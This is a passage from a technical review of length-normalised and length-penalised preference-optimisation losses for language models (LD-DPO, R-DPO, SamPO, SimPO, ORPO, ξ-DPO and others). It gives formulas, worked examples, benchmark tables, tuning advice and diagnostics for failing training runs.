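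|∂L/∂π_θ(y_w | x)| / |∂L/∂π_θ(y_l | x)| = π_θ(y_l | x) / π_θ(y_w | x)

In the worked pair, this ratio is e^70, or more than 10^30. The paper concludes that DPO strongly favours raising the probability of a long chosen response over lowering that of a short rejected one.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Training changes the model's parameters, and the gradient with respect to them multiplies each derivative by π_θ(y | x) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x). This cancels the probabilities and leaves both log-probability gradients with the same coefficient, as DPO's gradient formula shows. The only remaining imbalance is in the number of terms, which is 2 to 1 in the worked pair.

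The method does not depend on this analysis. LD-DPO counts each response in full up to the length of the shorter one, T, and multiplies the log-probabilities of all later tokens by a factor α between 0 and 1:

log π̂(y | x) = Σ_{t ≤ T} log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) + α · Σ_{t > T} log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

These discounted values replace the log-probabilities in the DPO loss. The discount has to apply to the reference model as well, or the log-ratios would not start at zero. At α = 1 the result is DPO, and at α = 0 the loss ignores the tail completely. (This α is unrelated to R-DPO's.)

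In the worked pair, the first 100 tokens of the chosen response contribute +5, and the next 100 contribute +2.5 at α = 0.5. The margin is 12.5, the logit is 1.25 and the loss is 0.25.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback, starting from both their own SFT versions and the developers' chat versions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with mean answer length in tokens in brackets.

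| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, SFT | 6.6% (220) | 6.7% (266) | 7.6% (198) | 8.8% (259) | 10.4% (208) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 23.5% (452) | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 26.1% (484) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 8.4% (167) | 12.6% (235) | 12.2% (155) | 14.6% (200) | 16.8% (144) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% (326) | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 40.8% (368) | 44.0% (308) |
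| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 7.6% (173) | 10.2% (204) | 8.8% (168) | 10.9% (187) | 12.1% (155) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 34.1% (373) | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 37.1% (399) | 40.9% (356) |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate in all six rows. Its answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's, and also shorter than the models' answers before preference training. Its average accuracy on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 0.1 to 0.9 points above DPO's. On Arena-Hard without style control, it scored about the same as DPO on the two Llama chat models and 7.8 points higher on Qwen2.

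However, the tuning favoured LD-DPO. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its α but list only one setting for R-DPO, α = 0.05. In the worked pair, this would add 5 to the logit and give the pair a weight of 0.0015, so a model trained with R-DPO would learn almost nothing from it. A parameter search in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) selected 0.003 for R-DPO and 0.3 for LD-DPO, which is within the range that Liu and colleagues found best for LD-DPO.

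Their best values of α for the chat models were 0.3 for Llama 2, 0.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Qwen2. They suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to length and need a milder discount, though this rests on only three models. Ignoring the tail altogether was never best, which indicates that the tail contains useful information. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, most of the shortening came as α fell from 1 to 0.5.

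In an ablation on the same model, discounting only long chosen responses shortened DPO's answers from 393 to 352 tokens, as expected. Discounting only long rejected responses shortened them just as much, to 351, which is surprising because it weakens the push against long text. One possible reason is that the discount slows the growth of the margin, so pairs with a short chosen response keep their influence for longer. Another is that the tail of a rejected response includes its end token, and lowering that token's probability may teach the model not to stop. Liu and colleagues tested neither explanation.

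### Penalising length and normalising for it

The table shows how each method treats the worked pair. The last two columns show the total pull on the chosen response and the total push on the rejected one, each calculated by multiplying the pair's weight by the sum of that response's token weights.

| | Logit | Pair's weight | Pull on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
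| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 2.50 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| SamPO, average draw | 1.00 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| LN-DPO, β = 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

R-DPO reduces the weight of the whole pair but keeps the 2 to 1 ratio between the responses. SamPO and LN-DPO equalise the responses, and LD-DPO partly equalises them. If the shorter response were the chosen one, R-DPO would increase the pair's weight. The other methods would treat each response the same way whichever one was chosen.

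Only R-DPO therefore acts on a bias in the labels. If raters choose long answers for their length alone, a model trained with a normalised loss can still learn that preference from the labels. Wu and Echarghaoui write that averaging removes the artificial advantage of long responses and lets training focus on stronger evidence of quality. Averaging removes the advantage that comes from summing, but it doesn't distinguish labels that reflect quality from labels that reflect length.

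The opposite risk is that a correction penalises an answer for being complete. Suppose a prompt asks two questions. The rejected response answers the first in 100 tokens, and the chosen response repeats that text and then answers the second in another 100, so everything that makes it better is in this tail. LD-DPO halves the weight of the tail at α = 0.5, and at α = 0 it would learn almost nothing from the pair. SamPO and LN-DPO also give each tail token half the weight of a token in the rejected response, though SamPO does so by including each token in only half of the draws. R-DPO doesn't change the token weights but reduces the weight of the whole pair. At its optimum, the policy still favours the complete answer if the reward for the extra content exceeds the length penalty. With α = 0.01 and 100 extra tokens, this requires raters to prefer the complete answer more than 73% of the time.

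The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. R-DPO adds a parameter whose effect depends on the response lengths and on β, since the optimal policy contains the penalty as α/β. LD-DPO's α is a proportion, which transfers more easily between datasets. SamPO adds no parameter, but its random draws add noise. If the chosen response's whole log-ratio came from two tokens, such as the digits of a result, a quarter of the draws would miss both. The noise seems to average out over a run. With three random seeds, a version of SamPO that also updates the reference model reached controlled win rates between 34.0% and 35.1% on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

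### Independent tests

Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO and SamPO on MultiPref, where annotators clearly favoured longer answers. They ran each method three times per model size. As before, the gap is how much more the policy agrees with annotators on pairs that differ greatly in length.

| | 0.5 billion parameters: tokens | Gap (points) | 8 billion parameters: tokens | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
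| Before preference training | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 13 | 378 | 9 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4 | 317 | −4 |
| SamPO | 421 | 9 | 383 | 6 |

R-DPO removed 77% and 89% of the length that DPO had added. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's on the smaller model and about as long on the larger one. These results fit the distinction between correcting the labels and correcting the scale. The choice of β may also have contributed. SamPO's margins are smaller than DPO's, so the same β constrains the policy less. On the smaller model, SamPO's KL divergence from the reference model was 0.044 per token, compared with 0.033 for DPO.

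Ferrara and colleagues take R-DPO's negative gap to mean that it reversed the bias and now prefers short answers. That reading may be too strict, because if length influenced the labels on pairs with very different lengths, a policy that judged only quality should agree with those labels less often than with the others, and its gap would also be negative. A larger penalty clearly did cause problems. At α = 0.02, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and its use of markdown, measured at equal length, rose above DPO's.

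SamPO also shortened answers when the preference labels favoured short ones. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to recall facts from a set of stories. The rejected response was longer than the chosen one in at least 98% of pairs. On multiple-choice questions, SamPO reached 57.3% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for DPO and 56.2% before preference training, but these differences could be due to chance. SamPO's answers shrank to two words that only named an option, although the prompt asked for reasoning first. Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest that once the long rejected responses lost their extra influence, the pull towards the short chosen ones dominated, but they did not test this.

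In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), adding SamPO to DPO on Mistral 7B raised the controlled win rate from 12.9% to 22.4% and shortened the answers by 16%. Adding it to SimPO barely changed the win rate (19.6% against 20.0%). This is expected from the formulas, because SimPO already averages over tokens, and a random sample of tokens has the same average up to noise.

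How R-DPO compares with DPO seems to depend on the starting model. In Huang and colleagues' Arena-Hard tests, the two methods had similar win rates (55.0% for R-DPO and 54.0% for DPO) and answer lengths when training started from an instruction-tuned model. When it started from an SFT model, R-DPO won only 28.7% with answers of 731 tokens, while DPO won 38.5% with answers of 921 tokens. The judge may have favoured the longer answers, but length alone cannot explain the gap, since SimPO won 47.0% with answers of 796 tokens.

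## Setting the parameters and recognising a failing run

In the *Tulu 3* comparison, length-normalised DPO scored from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on β, the learning rate and the number of epochs. This range is wider than the gap between the best runs of the different losses, so a poor setting can lower the score more than a poor choice of loss.

### Starting values

For SimPO, Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. These are the values they ended up with:

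| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10^−7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10^−7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10^−6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 × 10^−6 |

Two of the five values of γ lie just outside the recommended range, and the last row is far outside both ranges, so the recommendation is a starting point for a search. For all methods, batches of 128 pairs and a single epoch generally worked best.

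For ORPO, Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. (For the Mistral models, the paper mentions one epoch in one place and ten in another.)

The learning rate depends mainly on whether the model has already had supervised fine-tuning. One-stage ORPO has to teach a base model to answer at all, and Hong and colleagues set its peak rate at 8 × 10^−6, close to the 10^−5 they used for plain fine-tuning. In two-stage training, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned at 2 × 10^−5 and then ran the preference stage at 3 × 10^−7 to 10^−6, 20 to 67 times lower. They searched the same low range for ORPO when it started from a fine-tuned model. For length-normalised DPO, the best run in *Tulu 3*'s comparison used β = 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 for one epoch.

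### How β and γ interact

Let Δ be the chosen response's lead in average log-probability. The SimPO logit is then

βΔ − γ = β · (Δ − γ/β)

The target for the raw gap is therefore γ/β, and β sets how sharply a pair's weight falls once its gap passes that target. The table shows the weight σ(γ − βΔ) for three pairs, including the one from the worked example.

| | Δ = −0.5 | Δ = 0.2 (worked pair) | Δ = 1.0 |
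|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, γ = 1 (target gap 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| β = 10, γ = 1 (target gap 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
| β = 10, γ = 5 (target gap 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.007 |

Raising β from 2 to 10 with γ fixed also cuts the target gap, γ/β, to a fifth, so it is unclear which change affected the results. It is easier to search over β and γ/β.

Meng and colleagues varied γ on Mistral-Base. As γ increased, the model ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses, and they report that this can eventually make the model degenerate. γ therefore has to be chosen by evaluating generated text rather than by ranking accuracy.

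The best β depends on the starting model. On Mistral-Base, a smaller β gave a better win rate even though the policy moved further from the SFT model, perhaps because a weak SFT model is not worth staying close to. On Llama-3-Instruct, Meng and colleagues found that a β as large as 10 could work better.

### Attempts to remove the tuning

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, argue that γ is hard to set because its effect depends on how far apart the responses in a dataset already are. They trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on two kinds of pairs. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on pairs with small gaps, but hardly changed it on pairs with large gaps (31.5% and 30.2%). However, they used β = 2 for the small gaps and β = 10 for the large ones, so the target gap (γ/β) fell from 3 to 0.5 for the former and only from 0.6 to 0.1 for the latter. A target gap of 3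 means making the chosen response's typical token 20 times as probable as the rejected one's, which would probably harm a model on any data.

Their own loss replaces the difference between the two average log-probabilities, a_w and a_l, with a ratio:

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

L_ξ-DPO = LeakyReLU(ξ − m)²

Multiplying both averages by β would not change the ratio m, so β cancels out. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and the gradient treats its denominator as a constant. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so pairs that have passed the target ξ hardly affect training. Without LeakyReLU, the squared loss pulled these pairs back towards the target, and the controlled win rate on Llama 3 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

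For the worked pair, m is 0.2/2.0 = 0.10. To set ξ, one computes m for every pair under the starting model and takes a high percentile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model labelled the pairs and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. With these rules, the controlled win rate was 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's in four set-ups. The SimPO figures come from Wu and colleagues (2024), so the two methods were probably not run side by side. On writing database queries, where answers can be checked, the methods scored almost the same, at 69.0% and 68.7%.

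The rule removes a search but still requires choosing a percentile, and a poor choice can badly damage the model. Using the 99.9th percentile on Llama 3 pairs with strong labels cut the controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the SFT model's 24.0%, and the output became repetitive. This is unsurprising given the scale of ξ. At ξ = 0.35, the rejected response's average log-probability has to be about twice as far below zero as the chosen one's, and at ξ = 0.9 it has to be 19 times as far.

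It is also unclear whether the gaps justify the two percentiles. Fan and colleagues describe strongly labelled pairs as having small gaps, but for Llama 3 the 95th percentile of m was 0.35 with strong labels and 0.33 with weaker ones. The two datasets differ in their labels. A developer with a new dataset should try both percentiles on short runs.

Other methods keep SimPO's logit and give each pair its own margin, as AlphaDPO and RMiPO do. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, set the margin from the pair's standing in its training batch. Let r be the pair's β-scaled lead, and μ and s the mean and standard deviation of r in the batch:

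γ = max( μ · (μ − r)/s, 0 )

The margin is β · e^γ if γ is positive and zero otherwise. At β = 3, the worked pair has r = 0.6. In a batch with μ = 1.0 and s = 0.8, its γ is 0.5, its margin 4.9 and its weight 0.99. A pair with r = 1.2 gets no margin and a weight of 0.23. The method thus shifts training towards pairs that the policy ranks badly. When μ is negative, as it can be early in training, the pairs above the batch mean get the margin instead, and the worst-ranked pairs get none.

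AMaPO's controlled win rates were 1.4 to 4.4 points above the published SimPO scores. In the ablation, removing any part of the margin formula lowered the controlled win rate on Llama-3-Base, but on Llama-3-Instruct three of the four reduced versions did better than the full method, the best by 2.5 points. AMaPO also still requires tuning β, and the best value on Llama-3-Base was near 3.

### The weight λ in ORPO

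Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and followed the log-probabilities.

| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | rise | stay close to the chosen ones, no fall |
| 0.5 | rise | fall |
| 1.0 | fall | fall further |

The fall at λ = 1.0 probably comes from the wording that the two responses share. It cannot come from the direct pull on the chosen response, which is 1.71 for the worked pair, compared with a push of 0.63 on the rejected response.

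On MT-Bench, the model with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on STEM questions, humanities and role-play. Hong and colleagues suggest that a large λ ties the model too closely to the style of the chosen responses, which helps with open-ended prompts but hurts on questions with one right answer. Each category has only ten conversations, so this pattern is tentative and needs testing on a larger benchmark.

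### Which tokens count

An incorrect token count makes an averaged loss wrong without raising an error message. The length should include only the response's tokens. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) states that, in length-normalised DPO, the same mask removes the prompt from both the sum and the length.

Training code pads the sequences in a batch to a common length. If it divides by the padded length, both responses have the same divisor and the score is no longer normalised for length. With padding to 2,048 tokens, the worked pair's average log-probabilities would be −0.088 and −0.054, so the rejected response would score higher, and the SimPO loss would be 1.36 instead of 1.04.

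If the length included a 300-token prompt but the sum of log-probabilities did not, averages of −0.9 and −1.1 would become −0.36 and −0.275, which also reverses their order.

A model learns to stop from the token that ends each response, so that token should be included in both the sum of log-probabilities and the response length. Many tokenisers have no separate padding token, so developers reuse the end token for padding. Code that masks padding by token ID then also masks the real end of each response.

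If a length limit truncates responses at 150 tokens, the chosen response in the worked pair loses its last 50 tokens and its end token, while the rejected one keeps its end token. The only end token left in the loss is then the rejected response's, which training makes less probable. Hong and colleagues truncated sequences at 1,024 tokens for HH and 2,048 for UltraFeedback, and dropped examples whose prompts alone exceeded 1,024. It helps to count truncated chosen and rejected responses separately, and to drop the affected pairs if they are few.

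The chat template, which sets the markers around each turn, has to be the same in fine-tuning, preference training and evaluation. Meng and colleagues name a mismatch as one possible reason for lower mathematics scores after training. Yuan compared the token IDs that each stage's tokeniser produced for all 6,024 strings in the study, a check that takes minutes.

Option names can mislead in two widely used code bases, TRL from Hugging Face and open-instruct from the Allen Institute for AI. In TRL's 2025 releases, SimPO was a setting of the CPO trainer (`loss_type="simpo"`), and that trainer added an SFT term unless `cpo_alpha` was 0. The ORPO trainer used `beta` for λ. In open-instruct, `dpo_norm` selects length-normalised DPO. Names and defaults change between releases, so testing the code numerically is safer than relying on the documentation. Given made-up token log-probabilities that match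 the worked pair, correct code returns 0.20 for DPO at β = 0.1, 0.47 for length-normalised DPO at β = 5, 1.04 for SimPO at β = 2 and γ = 1, and 0.955 for ORPO at λ = 0.1.

### Likelihood displacement

In a run with likelihood displacement, the logged margin and ranking accuracy rise while the chosen response's average log-probability falls below its starting value. The chosen reward turns negative with DPO, but with SimPO it is negative from the start (−1.9 for the worked pair at β = 2), so only its change during training is informative.

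*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) examines which tokens lose probability by comparing each token's log-probability before and after training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO. Most changes lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10, so a few outlier tokens account for much of the displacement. In a 200-token response, a single drop of 10 lowers the average by 0.05, as much as the policy's total change in the worked pair. This may be why answers can improve while the chosen responses lose probability, since a few unusual words become much less likely and the rest of the text stays almost as likely as before.

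Their remedy is a penalty on changes in the combined likelihood of the two responses. With p for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, it is

λ · ( log[ (p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref) ] )²

This λ is unrelated to the one in ORPO. In the worked pair, one response has gained about as much as the other has lost, and the penalty is practically zero. Suppose instead that both had fallen, to averages of −1.2 and −1.8. Length-normalised DPO at β = 5 would have a loss of only 0.08, but the penalty at λ = 1 would be 0.21, so training would push the probabilities back up.

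A sum of geometric means is not a probability, and keeping it constant does not keep the probability of other responses constant. It is therefore better to judge the penalty by its results than by Im and colleagues' argument that probability must be conserved. N-DPO adds the penalty to length-normalised DPO, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO. The benchmark columns give the change from the starting model in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

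| Model | Loss | Controlled win rate | With penalty | Benchmarks | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 26.3% | 26.1% | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.2 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SimPO | 26.7% | 25.5% | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | DPO | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |
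| OLMo 7B SFT | SimPO | 5.2% | 8.7% | −0.7 | −4.8 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. Part of that gain may come from averaging, since the DPO baseline uses sums, although an ablation without the penalty scored lower on AlpacaEval. For SimPO the results are mixed. (The paper's abstract gives a relative gain of more than 20% for Llama on AlpacaEval 2, but its results amount to 15%.)

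An SFT term on the chosen response also counters displacement, but its side effects vary widely. In the same experiments, DPO with an SFT term raised Mistral's benchmark average by 3.9 points but cut Llama's controlled win rate from 18.8% before training to 4.1%. Before adding any term, it makes sense to try a lower learning rate, or a smaller γ or λ, and to look at the data. Nearly identical responses tend to lose probability together. Meng and colleagues point to mathematics pairs in which the right and wrong answers differ by a single token, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5.

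### Answers that grow too long or shrink

Long, repetitive output can come from a summed score without a reference model, a target gap that is far too large (as with the wrong percentile in ξ-DPO), or an end token missing from the loss. The preference logs can look excellent throughout, because the symptoms appear only in sampled text, as a rising mean length, more answers that hit the token limit and more repeated phrases. If the answers run to the limit without repeating themselves, the end token is the first thing to check. If they repeat phrases, the target gap or the learning rate is probably too high.

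Even when the code is correct, the data can cause a milder increase in response length. Averaging over tokens gives the end token more weight in a shorter response. If the rejected response is usually the shorter of the pair, this may teach the model to stop later.

Answers become too short when the length penalty is too strong, as with R-DPO at α = 0.02, or when the labels favour short responses. Mean length then falls below the SFT model's, and scores on tasks that need written reasoning usually fall too. The remedies are to reduce the penalty and to check the pairs whose rejected response is much longer than the chosen one.

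### Drift without a reference model

The usual logs of a SimPO or ORPO run do not show how far the policy has moved from its starting model. Estimating the KL divergence between them requires a saved copy of the SFT model. Every few hundred steps, one samples the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts and averages log π_θ(y | x) − log π_SFT(y | x) over them. The saved model runs only during these checks, so SimPO keeps most of the memory and time it saves by training without a reference model.

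A distance from the starting model that keeps growing after the win rate has levelled off is a reason to stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint. A large distance alone does not mean that a run has failed, as the Mistral-Base runs with a small β show. In Meng and colleagues' runs, a larger β kept SimPO closer to its starting model, though the effect was weaker than in DPO. If a lower learning rate and a larger β are not enough, length-normalised DPO is an alternative that averages the score over the response's length and keeps a reference model. The risk is higher when new responses are generated during training, since the reference-free objective was unstable in online tests.

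### Loss of other abilities

Users complained that the SimPO models based on Llama 3 had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues then repeated the training at three learning rates. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
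| SimPO, 4 × 10^−7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, 5 × 10^−7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, 1 × 10^−6 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10^−7 raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by 20. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have released the worst of the three models for most purposes. For Gemma 2 9B, the GSM8K score stayed within a point of its starting value at learning rates between 6 × 10^−7 and 10^−6. Developers therefore have to find the safe rate for each model.

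Adding an SFT term to SimPO reduced the loss in mathematical performance but made chat performance worse. In a separate evaluation on GSM8K, the Llama model scored 68.7% before SimPO training, 55.7% after it and 64.1% when the SFT term was included. The term lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

Even with such a term, training can damage abilities that the preference data don't cover. Yuan trained Qwen3.5 4B with length-normalised DPO (β = 0.5) plus an SFT term of weight 0.5. The learning rate was 5 × 10^−5, and the training used LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of the full model. The 549 training pairs concerned company filings. In most pairs, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures and dates. In the others, the rejected response called the wrong software tool.

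Yuan ran eight random seeds and settled on the analysis before seeing the results of the final study. Each of three tasks had 160 items, and accuracy on a task counted as preserved only if it reliably changed by no more than 5 points.

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in the correct answer's log-probability, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | −0.6 | −0.15 |
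| Write a tool call | −3.5 | −1.04 |
| Assign a request to one of five labels | −30 | −1.47 |

Extraction passed the test, but tool calls failed it, even though they were the only task with matching pairs in the training data. Performance fell most on the labelling task, mainly while the margin grew from 1 to 3.

The usual warning sign was absent because the chosen reward stayed flat. More than 96% of the final margin of about 7 came from the rejected responses, whose average log-probability fell by 14.2 per token, making a typical rejected token more than a million times less probable. A small β contributes to such extremes because a logit of 7 requires an average gap of 14 per token at β = 0.5, but only 1.4 at β = 5. A larger β or stopping at a smaller margin might have limited the damage, but Yuan tested neither. The study also had no run without the SFT term, so it cannot show which part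 of the loss caused the damage. It covers only one small model and easily separable synthetic pairs.

With strict string matching, extraction accuracy seemed to drop to 62% midway through training, but it was 99% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer. Margins also differed by up to a factor of 3.4 between the compressed 4-bit model used in training and the uncompressed one, so margins from runs with different numerical precision are not comparable.

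Training can also make a model overconfident, as the length penalty did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. An evaluation with checkable answers should therefore record, before and after training, how confident the model was when it was wrong, using its stated confidence or its token probabilities.

### What to log

All quantities refer to held-out prompts or pairs, with the SFT model's values as the baseline.

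| Quantity | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of chosen and rejected responses | Both fall while the margin rises | Likelihood displacement |
| Largest drop of a single token | Far outside the usual range | A few outlier tokens cause the displacement |
| Rejected log-probability | Falls by several units per token, chosen flat | Extreme suppression; test unrelated tasks |
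| Ranking accuracy and win rate | Accuracy rises, win rate falls | γ, ξ or the number of steps is too large |
| Mean length and share of answers at the token limit | Both rise sharply | Missing end token, wrong token count or too large a target gap |
| Mean length | Falls below the SFT model's | Length penalty too strong, or labels that favour brevity |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | Keeps rising after the win rate levels off | Drift; return to an earlier checkpoint |
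| Score on checkable tasks | Falls while the win rate rises | Learning rate too high, or loss of other abilities |
| Confidence on wrong answers | Rises | More confident errors, even if accuracy is unchanged |

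## Choosing between the losses on controlled comparisons

If settings can change a score more than the loss does, a ranking of losses may only show which of them the researchers tuned best. A fair comparison uses the same starting model, the same preference pairs and about the same amount of tuning for every loss. It also reports answer lengths and confidence intervals.

Unequal tuning can make one loss look better than another that is equally good. Suppose all runs have the same true quality, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 5 runs will score about 1.2 points above the true value, and the best of 24 about 1.9 points. A loss with 24 settings to search will then look about 0.8 points better than a loss with 5, if the same benchmark is used to select the run and to report its score.

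### SimPO's lead in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other preference losses in four set-ups. The two Base set-ups start from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on UltraChat and use UltraFeedback pairs. The two Instruct set-ups start from released chat models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, for SimPO and four of the other losses. One of these, IPO, is related to DPO but uses a squared loss to pull the gap between the two log-ratios towards a target of 1/(2β).

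| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO led the next best method by 3.6 to 4.8 points. On Arena-Hard, its lead over DPO ranged from 1.2 points on Llama-3-Instruct to 7.5 on Llama-3-Base. CPO scored slightly higher than SimPO on Mistral-Instruct (22.6 against 21.0), but CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average, and the Arena-Hard score does not adjust for length.

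Within each set-up, every method started from the same model and trained on the same preference pairs. Sampling error alone is unlikely to produce leads of about four points in all four set-ups. A likelier weakness is that some baselines may not have reached their best settings, although Meng and colleagues say that they tuned every baseline thoroughly.

Training with SimPO also raised Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. This put it ahead of all other models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The comparison is with the original Gemma, so it does not show whether DPO would have done as well.

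SimPO also took about 20% less time and 10% less memory. The memory saving is modest because the reference model is a small part of the total. In full fine-tuning with the usual optimiser, each parameter needs about 16 bytes for its weight, gradient and optimiser state, and a frozen copy adds only 2.

Meng and colleagues note that DPO can match this memory use if the code runs the reference model separately from training. Storing the reference model's two log-probabilities for each of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback takes about 1 megabyte. Every run in a search over β can reuse them, so the only extra time is a single pass over the data.

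### DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO over a grid of settings

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, asked which loss is most likely to work for someone who can do only a few training runs. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety-related preference pairs and tested it on prompts from a different dataset, HH. A separate reward model scored the answers. The table compares the best run of each loss, with LN-DPO and SimPO shown as changes relative to DPO.

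| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean length (tokens) | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Win rate against the chosen responses | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

The best models from the three losses produced answers of similar quality, but the two averaged losses led to shorter answers. In a direct comparison, the best SimPO model beat the best DPO model on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. The search covered 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and 5 values of β for DPO, so SimPO's small lead could come from its larger search.

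The lower KL divergence partly reflects the shorter answers, because the divergence is a sum over tokens. Dividing it by the mean length gives roughly 0.46 per token for DPO, 0.40 for LN-DPO and 0.47 for SimPO. Per token, SimPO moved about as far from the SFT model as DPO did, and only LN-DPO stayed closer.

The losses differed more when the settings were not ideal. Among runs at the 75th percentile of each loss, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3% of prompts, and many DPO runs learned nothing beyond the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that the averaged losses are more robust. Part of the difference may come from the β values tested. At 120 tokens per response, LN-DPO's values of 1 to 3.5 are equivalent to about 0.008 to 0.03 in a summed loss, but four of DPO's five values were 0.05 or higher, so most DPO runs had a much stronger penalty for leaving the reference model.

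Answer length also depended on tuning. Among the best quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO, while SimPO's answers stayed the shortest overall.

Ahrabian and colleagues still recommend LN-DPO over SimPO in some cases, because SimPO has no term that limits drift. They also suggest that LN-DPO is less sensitive to wrong labels. At the first step, LN-DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, whereas SimPO gives more weight to pairs that the starting model ranks against the label, which are likely to include the mislabelled ones. The experiments did not test this by adding wrong labels, and they cover only one model.

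### Eight losses with tuned settings

The most thorough comparison is by Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026 version). They compared eight losses, always starting from a fine-tuned model, and tried at least six values of β for each, usually with three or four learning rates. They removed the fine-tuning terms from ORPO and ASFT and added a β to both.

The eight losses differ in how they score a response and in how the scores enter the loss. Most use DPO's log-ratio to a reference model as the score, while ORPO and ASFT use odds and SimPO uses the average log-probability. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each response, which pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down regardless of the gap between them.

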